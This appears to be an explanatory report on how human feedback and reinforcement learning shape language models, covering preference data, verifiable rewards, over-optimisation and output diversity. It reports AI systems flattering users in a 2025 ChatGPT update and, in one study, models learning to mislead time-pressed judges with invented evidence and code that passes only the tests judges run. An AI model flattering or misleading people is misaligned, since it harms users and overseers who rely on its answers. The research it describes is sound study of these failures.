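Feedback also addresses the model's own mistakes, whereas much human text repeats what the model already gets right. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea precise. It proves that under certain conditions the preferences in a dataset encode the difference between the current model and the desired one, and that DPO's formula is then the only one that recovers the desired model. In tests on real datasets of instructions and answers, the preferences fit this description better than they fit a description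 of the desired model itself. If that holds generally, a comparison only has to convey the correction, which takes fewer bits than the whole answer.

A reward model trained on relatively few human choices can score a great many answers. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarisation reward model on 64,832 choices, which hold at most one bit each, or about 8 kilobytes in total, as much as three pages of plain text. That was enough to steer a model to summaries that people preferred to the original posters' own. It worked because the reward model started as a language model, which had already learned from human text what a faithful summary looks like. It only had to learn from the choices which of the qualities it could recognise were worth rewarding. Feedback is efficient, then, but its efficiency depends on earlier training on human writing.

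### Edits and written critiques

An edit or a critique carries more information than a click because it is a piece of writing. When the shop employee deletes the request to post the broken lamp back and types "Please keep the lamp. We'll refund you today", she adds about a dozen tokens, or about 24 bits even at 2 bits each. Unlike her click, the new text includes the shop's actual policy, which no draft had mentioned.

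*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a model can learn from critiques. A small coding model, CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, attempted beginners' Python problems, and people wrote down what was wrong with programs that failed their tests. One program was supposed to add up every other number in a list but added up all of them. The annotator explained this and suggested taking the numbers in steps of two. A second copy of the model, trained to make repairs, used this feedback to rewrite the program. The researchers then trained the original model to imitate the repairs that passed the tests.

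The model then solved 36% of 100 test problems at the first attempt, up from 26% before any of this training. Training it on the dataset's human-written solutions instead lowered the score to 22%. Using the critiques also worked better than training on human-written repairs. This is the clearest case of feedback working better than human-written training data, but the method also needed people to write repairs to train the repairing model, and automatic tests to remove repairs that failed. CodeGen was also a very weak model by current standards, so it had simple mistakes to correct. On summaries, which no automatic test could filter, using critiques of up to 5,000 outputs worked at least as well as training on human-written summaries.

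A model can learn to improve answers from a small number of human critiques. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (Jin, Mehri and colleagues, 2023) trained an open model on at most 1,000 human critiques and revisions, then had it criticise and rewrite ChatGPT's answers. The rewritten answers won 56.6% of comparisons with the originals after one round of rewriting and 65.9% after five.

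The users' complaints in Meta's WildChat study helped much less, probably because the users knew less and put less effort into what they wrote. Chen and colleagues' annotators identified the bug and how to fix it, while WildChat's users often just asked for more detail, which a model can work out without them.

### A judge can only choose what turns up

Suppose a model writes a particular reply with probability q, and a judge picks one of K drafts. The chance that the reply appears among the drafts is at most K × q. Even if the judge picks it whenever it appears, training the model to reproduce her picks makes it at most K times as likely.

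Choosing among four drafts can make a reply at most four times as likely in each round of judging and retraining. A reply that starts at one in a million must become 500,000 times as likely to reach one in two. That takes at least ten rounds, since nine fourfold increases give a factor of 262,144 and ten give 1,048,576. In practice the first round is the hardest, because the judge would go through 250,000 sets of four drafts, on average, before she saw the reply once. She can't choose a reply that the model never produces.

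This bound treats every reply as a separate item, and neural networks don't learn that way. A model that gets a reward for checking its arithmetic in one problem may start checking it in others. It may also combine two habits and write something it would never have written before. Researchers have argued since 2025 about how much a model can learn this way. They have mostly studied verifiable rewards, but the question is the same for human feedback, because in both cases the model learns from scores on its own attempts.

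### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the argument with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, models trained by reinforcement learning easily beat their base models. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, the share of training problems solved on the first try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

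Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models more reliable at things they could already do, but that the models could no longer solve some problems they used to solve occasionally. Their measurements showed that the base model was already likely to write the solutions the trained model produced. Training on worked examples from DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, instead raised the score at every k, so outside examples could add something that rewards for the model's own attempts had not.

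A base model given hundreds of attempts can also reach some right answers by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if the reasoning is correct too, and on that measure the trained models do better than the base models at every number of attempts. This weakens Yue and colleagues' original result for mathematics but doesn't remove it. They had read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the base model overtook the trained one with enough attempts on programming problems, where a guess will rarely pass all the tests.

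The choice of base model also matters. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a trained version of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model for every k up to 128. Yue and colleagues had tested models from the same project that were built on Qwen and Llama instead. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the kinds of solutions a model learns to build. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, it could handle more numbers than it had trained on, and it built expressions with structures that did not appear in training.

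Work from 2026 suggests that both camps were partly right. *Ring-Zero* (2026) covers reinforcement learning on a model with a trillion parameters. The share of problems the model solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its first-try score kept climbing. So the model first learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, and later became more reliable on the ones it could. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before training and right after it. Given 64 attempts, the model could solve all 29 even before training.

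*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses at large k to problems that the base model rarely solves. The likely explanation is that training samples a few attempts at each of these problems, often all wrong, and the model settles on a wrong approach before it produces a right one.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) ran an experiment to show when reinforcement learning can get started. She taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Each test problem required two to four operations in a row, including at least one of each. Some models had practised the operations only separately, while others had also seen 100 or 300 worked examples that combined them. All the models then had the same reinforcement learning. The table gives their first-try success before and after this training.

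| Examples of combined operations | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Every model in the table could carry out each operation perfectly on its own. Without examples that combined the two, the Qwen models never solved a test problem in 64 attempts and learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because there were no successes to reward. A hundred such examples were enough for reinforcement learning to work. Gemma went from zero to nearly half without them, because it already had a few successes to build on. Qu checked its training logs and found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began.

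That detail may explain why similar studies disagree, since a few unnoticed successes at the start could change the result. Qu recounts a 2025 experiment in which models learned to combine skills through reinforcement learning alone. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, but models that had seen no combined problems did not improve.

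A more detailed reward can help where successes are rare. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, took one problem from a mathematics competition that a Qwen model solved 3.9% of the time. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised this to 10.2%. When a judge model gave partial credit for each of five key steps, it rose to 92.2%, and the model found valid routes that differed from the reference solution. The K-fold limit therefore does not always hold, because partial credit lets a model build up to an answer that it would almost never reach in one go. But the researchers had to know the solution to decide which steps deserved credit. They also trained and tested the model on the same problem, and a version first trained to avoid the right answer never reached it, even with partial credit.

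Clay and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model on 100 math problems with random rewards, which hold no information about the answers, and its math scores went up. The scores rose because the model's most likely answers became more likely, and many of them were right. The same training cut another model's score on grade-school problems from 86% to about 32%. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that the feedback taught the model anything.

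Most of these experiments used small models and short problems, so we can't tell from them how far the largest models can go. But across the experiments, a model needs some successes, or at least recognisable progress, before feedback on its own attempts can improve it. If it has neither, somebody has to supply examples.

### Why rankings can miss the best model

More comparisons won't always help. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) proved this using voting theory in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. Their result holds even if the developer has unlimited comparisons from annotators who never make mistakes, and can get a new judgement on any pair of answers at any time.

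In this simplified picture, a pretrained model has a fixed set of ways of answering, and post-training only changes which of them it uses for which request. Every answer has a numerical value, but annotators say only which of two answers has the higher value. There are also far more possible requests than the model can tell apart, so it has to answer some requests the same way even though they call for different answers.

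In an example with made-up numbers, patterned on one in their paper, the shop receives three emails, two routine and one tricky. The model can't tell in advance which is which, so it has to use the same approach for all three.

| Approach | Routine email | Routine email | Tricky email | Total value | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Check the order first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
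| Pass it to a manager | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Checking the order first is the best policy overall, but it isn't the top-ranked approach for any single email. The ranking points follow the Borda count, a voting rule that here gives each approach two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Earlier researchers had shown that standard RLHF is equivalent to this rule. With the emails as voters and the approaches as candidates, answering at once wins.

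A better voting rule can't solve the problem. If the three values of 0.9 were 0.1 instead, checking first would total only 0.3, and answering at once would be the right choice. But every ranking would stay the same, so a method that uses only rankings must make the same choice in both cases and will be wrong in one of them.

Zhao and colleagues proved a general version. For any pretrained model and any training method that uses only comparisons, there is some goal for which the best achievable model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √S, where S is the number of ways of answering. With 100 ways, the shortfall can be on the order of tenfold. This is a worst-case result, so it means that no such method avoids the shortfall for every goal, but RLHF can still work well for many goals, as it has for following instructions and for safety. The result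 holds even when people agree. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the separate problem of users who want different things.

The Bradley–Terry formula infers the size of a preference from how often people choose each answer. According to Zhao and colleagues, noisy choices can therefore provide information that perfect rankings lack if the noise follows the formula exactly, but nobody can verify that it does, and with a slightly different formula the worst case gets even worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, add that most datasets contain only one choice for each pair, so there is no frequency to measure. They also point out that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula gives both improvements the same weight.

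A few scores would be enough to remove the difficulty. According to Zhao and colleagues, a number of scores proportional to the square of log S keeps the shortfall below a fixed factor, however many ways of answering the model has. Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for each of more than 25,000 pairs. Annotators reported that this took them only 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. In one pair the worse answer was only a spreadsheet error message, and the improvement scored 6.34 on a standardised scale. In another, both answers were correct and one was a little more polished, and the improvement scored 0.13. A comparison would have recorded each as one win. Models trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than models trained on choices alone, and they did better on a standard chat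 benchmark. Nobody paid real money, so the amounts are only what annotators said they would pay, but they seem to be informative and quick to collect.

Zhao and colleagues think that rankings held back reasoning in particular. Reasoning models often stop and recheck a step, and most of these checks are unnecessary. Rechecking therefore makes answers a little worse on most problems and much better on a few. The researchers produced two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with rechecking and one without, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them as an annotator would. It chose the one without rechecking in a large majority of cases. Because the annotator was a model, the test only suggests how people would choose. Developers could tell annotators not to mark rechecking down, but they would first have to know that it helps.

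### When a program can judge

A verifiable reward avoids the voting problem. A test program scores each attempt 1 or 0, the scores mean the same thing for every problem, and their sum is the number of problems solved, which the developer wants to raise. This makes verifiable rewards another substitute for human-written answers that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Zhao and colleagues credit them with the biggest advances in reasoning and tool use.

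A computer check can also settle questions that no panel of annotators could. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, so human judgement helped to find the proof, but its correctness does not depend on human preferences.

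People still have to state the theorem, write the tests or supply the answer key, and the checking program checks output only against these, so code can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain.

### What has to come from outside

Suppose the shop gets a new ten-digit phone number for refunds on Monday. A model that guesses will include the right number in one draft out of ten billion, on average. The employee could type the number for the model. She could in principle convey it by answering yes-or-no questions instead, but that would take at least 34 of them, and someone would have to arrange the drafts so that each answer halved the remaining possibilities.

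A model can't learn about recent developments, such as who won yesterday's election or what a new software library does, by having people rank its guesses. A person or a machine has to observe them and record what happened. A model that runs the new library and reads the error message has learned something that nobody wrote down, and a program with access to a shop's order system can look up which lamps customers returned. Such observations can replace some of the reports that programmers used to post on Stack Overflow, but only for things that a machine can try out or measure.

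Know-how that people have never written down is harder to teach through feedback. An employee may know that lamps from one supplier keep arriving broken because the boxes are too thin. If she rejects a draft that blames the courier, her click doesn't show why. She could explain in a critique, but only if a draft raised the subject and she had the time. When she writes from scratch, she can mention the problem even if no draft has raised it.

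Human text also covers subjects that no developer thought to teach. Ord gives the examples of fashion advice, Ming dynasty politics and Harry Potter fan fiction, and he suspects that this breadth is why pretraining produced so many abilities that surprised the models' own developers. He thinks reinforcement learning gives models great depth in the areas developers choose and much less outside them. Human feedback covers somewhat more subjects than that, since users bring their own questions, but only those the model is asked about.

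## When do people's judgements lead training astray?

Training goes wrong when people consistently prefer something other than good work, such as flattery, or when they lack the time or information to tell good work from bad. It can also go wrong when their judgements are sound, because the reward model learns those judgements imperfectly and the language model then learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Collecting more comparisons helps with this last problem but not with the first two.

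### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

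OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company chooses how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The buttons were probably not the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

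Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The A/B test was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, and users who reward flattery in training will also reward it in a test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the pre-release tests measured it.

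OpenAI trusted the numbers and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours. Later that year, the Allen Institute faced a similar choice with Olmo 3 and followed its testers' judgement. OpenAI now says it will block a release over testers' concerns even if the A/B results are good.

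The company also planned to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but not with flattery they keep enjoying. Long-term satisfaction is also harder to use for training than a click, because a user who is happy after three months has read hundreds of answers, and it is unclear which of them made the user happy.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

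In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. They consider requests in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. In their main results, they assume that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula or a similar one. They also assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits them perfectly, and training that reaches the exact solution of the objective with the KL penalty. These assumptions rule out other sources of error, so any problem that remains must come from the raters' preferences.

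The exact solution is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time. Shown one agreeing and one correcting answer, raters pick the agreeing one 62% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a gap of about 0.5 points. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(1), or about 2.7, and the model now agrees 40% of the time. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 148, and the model agrees 97% of the time. The raters' preference was mild, but the model now agrees almost always.

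The general result covers answers with many different scores. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(r / β)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(r/β). In gentle training, where β is large, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. In harder training, where β is small, the highest-scoring answers matter most, so a few flattering answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if agreeing answers score lower on average. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If the model in the example had started out agreeing only once in a thousand times, it would end up agreeing 0.3% of the time with β at 0.5 and 13% with β at 0.1.

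Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without making the model more sycophantic. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The formula gives agreement an advantage of 0.4 points in each of the nine pairs and a disadvantage of 4.6 in the tenth, so the average favours correction. Strong objections to a few terrible answers can therefore outweigh a general preference for agreement, at least when training changes the model only slightly.

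Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worse when people rate answers to their own requests, as ChatGPT's users do when they click thumbs up or down. They have not tested this, but if they are right, models trained on ratings from hired annotators, who judge strangers' conversations, should be less sycophantic than models trained on users' ratings.

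Researchers tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a hint of a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others. A reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy overall while increasing it on about a third of the questions, and an average across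 all questions would hide that increase.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy, which equals the 0.5-point gap in the 20% example. The corrected model is closer to what ordinary training would have produced than any other model that is no more sycophantic than the starting one. The correction therefore keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from feedback, but it doesn't remove sycophancy that was there at the start.

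The correction is still theoretical, though Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a cruder penalty of this kind worked. The correction requires a detector that recognises agreement with a user's belief even when the user only implies it, and someone has to know which beliefs are false. The model may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### When the reward model is the weak point

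Reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, so they overrate some answers. Training makes the overrated answers more common along with the good ones. Past a certain point, the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and checked the results with the large one. Some experiments used reinforcement learning, and others used best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes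 n answers and the reward model picks one.

The true score rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the two, the curves are

best-of-n: true score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d · (a − b · log d)

The starting model's score counts as zero. Here a measures how much the early steps help, and b measures how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data with up to 1,000 answers per request, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

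Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than chance. The KL penalty kept the language model from moving as far from its starting point, but it didn't improve the true score at any given distance, so stopping the training early would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

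*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. The curve from reinforcement learning fitted the results well, though a simple parabola in d fitted them about equally well. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

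Gao and colleagues had found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the improvement in the true score is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If the answers' true scores follow a bell curve, the best of 2M answers is about √(2 log(2M)) standard deviations above the average, so even a perfect judge can't find one much better than that. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by only about 40%. A developer with more data can let the model move further from its starting point, but only in proportion to log M. Moving less than that leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and moving further risks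 over-optimisation.

The proof assumes that the answers' scores are unrelated, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise to new answers, as one did in OpenAI's summarisation work. But the formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model.

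All three studies treated a model's judgements as correct, so they show what happens when a reward model predicts those judgements badly, but not what happens when the judgements themselves are wrong. If the judge rated flattery highly, these experiments would count a flattering model as a success.

### Judges who can't check

Some wrong answers look right to anyone without the time to check them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes such answers more common. In one task, a model read a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers; they had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged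 the programs; they had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which is roughly how their judges checked code.

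| Task and reward | Change in judges' approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the answers' accuracy, but judges approved of them more often. In the first setting, the judges did worse than chance. They were no less careful than before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read, so judges had to rely on their own tests. One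 program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

Researchers often cited this result as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found that the training was far from ordinary. The code cut the passages to about a tenth of their length, which left too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models weren't given the passages at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its reward could depend only on how plausible its answers sounded.

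Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed near chance, still without reward hacking. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut short, but they did not retrain that model.

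Wen's team said the missing information was part of the design, since real judges with little time can't read long sources either. That may be true of some annotation work, but it narrows the finding. The human results are valid for these models and show that a model can learn to persuade people when its reward comes from a judge who can't check the facts. They do not show that RLHF usually has this effect. Models that Wen's team trained on actual correctness gave more correct answers and misled judges far less often when they were wrong.

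### How careful are annotators?

Two careful people can disagree about which draft is better, so a developer can't tell from a single odd choice whether an annotator was careless. Even in Wen and colleagues' programming task, which had right answers, the correlation between two judges' verdicts was only 0.63. Coyne argues that agreement between annotators is a fair measure of quality when they are judging facts or applying the designers' policy, but makes no sense as one when they are supposed to represent a population with different tastes, because a group that agreed on everything would be a poor sample.

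*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets to be noise. The paper models an annotator who considers some pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. An auditor could look for guessing by checking a sample of her choices, but in three of the four datasets examined, so many pairs were close calls that even an ideal auditor would need 100 to 500 choices per annotator to reach a reliable verdict. If she makes 1,000 choices a week, a weekly audit would mean redoing 10% to 50% of her work. A company that could pay experts to do this could hire them as annotators instead, but it would still need to check their work.

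One proposal is to give annotators some of the same pairs of drafts twice. Suppose a fully careful annotator repeats her choice 95% of the time. An annotator who guesses on a fifth of the pairs will repeat her choice about 86% of the time, and a developer can measure that difference without knowing the right answers. The method detects guessing but not bias, so an annotator who always picks the more flattering or more familiar-sounding draft will pass easily.

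### Experts, guidelines and AI assistance

Giving human judges more help can make their judgements more useful for training. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators check preference data under three conditions, and trained a reward model on each set of results. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points. It rose by 1.1 points when they also had notes on what the user wanted and a guideline, much like a rubric, for judging that particular request. It rose by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines, run code and consult AI assistants, as long as they made the final decision themselves. The annotators were the same throughout, so these differences came from the help they had.

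The team also compared ways of combining human and AI labels. Filtering new data with AI judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance, whereas human filtering improved it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar cases that people had already decided gave a result 0.9 points better than AI alone, but still below human filtering in this test. The combined method can be used at a larger scale, because a modest number of human decisions can guide the labelling of millions of pairs. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting data beat every other open reward model on all seven benchmarks the team used. The AI judges were those available in 2025, and stronger ones may need less guidance.

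People can also concentrate on the comparisons that AI gets wrong. For *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model labelled all the pairs of responses, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. They then sent people many of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the label or found no clear preference, because those labels were more likely to be wrong. After several rounds, the labels were as accurate as full human annotation, with 6% to 7% of the human effort. But Xu and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with human choices. The method saves work when those choices are good, but if people shared a taste for flattery, it would reproduce that too.

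Experts help most with questions of fact. According to Coyne, a doctor's judgement of whether medical advice is correct deserves more weight than a layperson's because the doctor knows more, but her training gives her no special authority on what a system should be allowed to say to the public. A developer who asks only "which answer is better?" can't tell whether a choice reflects the doctor's knowledge or her taste in prose, so Coyne recommends asking about correctness and writing style separately.

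### What people can judge without being able to write it

Meta's comparison with judging a painting holds best when the judge can see everything that matters. A reader can tell whether a story is gripping, an explanation makes sense to her or an email sounds cold, even if she writes badly. She can also judge a summary if she has read the original. In these cases her opinion is a large part of what the developer wants to know, though the developer still needs to check whether flattery may have swayed it.

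People can also judge work they couldn't have done themselves when checking it is much easier than doing it. Someone who could never have written a route planner can try it on a few journeys, and a reader who couldn't have researched a report can look up its sources. Checking takes time and tools, which most annotators don't have by default. The check must also cover what matters. Two easy tests were not enough to check Wen's programs, and Cursor's rewards didn't account for the edits that its model avoided making.

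People's judgements are least reliable when the mistakes in a piece of work are omissions, or only show up years later. A contract may lack a clause that nobody will need until there is a dispute, and a program may work perfectly until someone attacks it. To notice such mistakes, the person judging needs much of the knowledge needed to do the work well, and often nearly as much time as doing it would take. This is true of a great deal of work in law, medicine, engineering and research, where experts who stop doing the work themselves may also become worse at judging it.

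A single email can contain all of these cases. Anyone can tell whether the reply about the broken lamp is polite, and a program can check the order number. Only someone who knows the shop will notice that the reply shouldn't ask for the lamp back. If the customer wrongly believes that the law entitles her to double her money back, she will probably approve of the reply that agrees with her.

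## How much variety do models lose in post-training, and at which stage?

Even with careful judging, a model can give almost the same good answer every time it gets the same request. Post-training removed about two thirds of the variety in meaning from the answers of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's openly documented model. Most of the loss happened during supervised fine-tuning, when Olmo 3 learned to imitate other models' answers, and less happened during training on preferences. Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, but the share varies greatly from task to task.

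### Counting different answers

Suppose a model drafts three replies to the customer with the broken lamp. The first apologises and offers a refund, the second does the same in completely different words, and the third offers to send a new lamp before she leaves on Friday. These count as three answers if the measure compares wording, but two if it compares meaning.

The simplest measure is the share of word sequences that are distinct. "We are sorry" and "we are so sorry" contain five two-word sequences between them, four of them distinct, so they score 0.8. Long texts repeat sequences more often by chance, so researchers usually correct for length. By this measure, all three replies are very different, because they share few words.

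Researchers compare meanings using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance. If the two refund replies had a similarity of 0.9, and each had a similarity of 0.5 to the offer of a new lamp, the three distances would be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, with an average of 0.37.

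The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Each λ is an eigenvalue of the table of similarities between the answers, divided by the number of answers. The λs add up to 1 and show how evenly the answers spread over separate directions of meaning. For two answers with similarity s, the λs are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two identical answers score 1, two unrelated ones score 2, and two with a similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4. Sixteen answers made up of eight copies each of two unrelated texts also score 2.

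Researchers can apply any of these measures to many answers to one prompt, or to answers to different prompts. The shop's model has little variety within a prompt if it writes the same refund offer to every owner of a broken lamp, and little variety across prompts if it opens its replies about broken lamps, late parcels and lost passwords with "I completely understand your frustration". The shop may well want to make the same offer for every broken lamp, but regular customers will get tired of the stock opening.

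### An early comparison of SFT and RLHF

Before 2023, researchers had mostly counted word sequences to measure variety, and had found that RLHF reduced it in a few settings. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the first careful comparison. They trained versions of LLaMA, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on the Reddit posts and human choices that OpenAI had collected for its summarisation work. They also tested LLaMA models that other researchers had trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 16 answers to each of 500 inputs. To measure variety across inputs, they pooled one answer to each.

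After RLHF, a model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than after SFT. Summaries of different posts lost less variety, and the loss appeared on only some measures. RLHF also made the models better, including on kinds of input they had not trained on, so developers seemed to face a trade-off.

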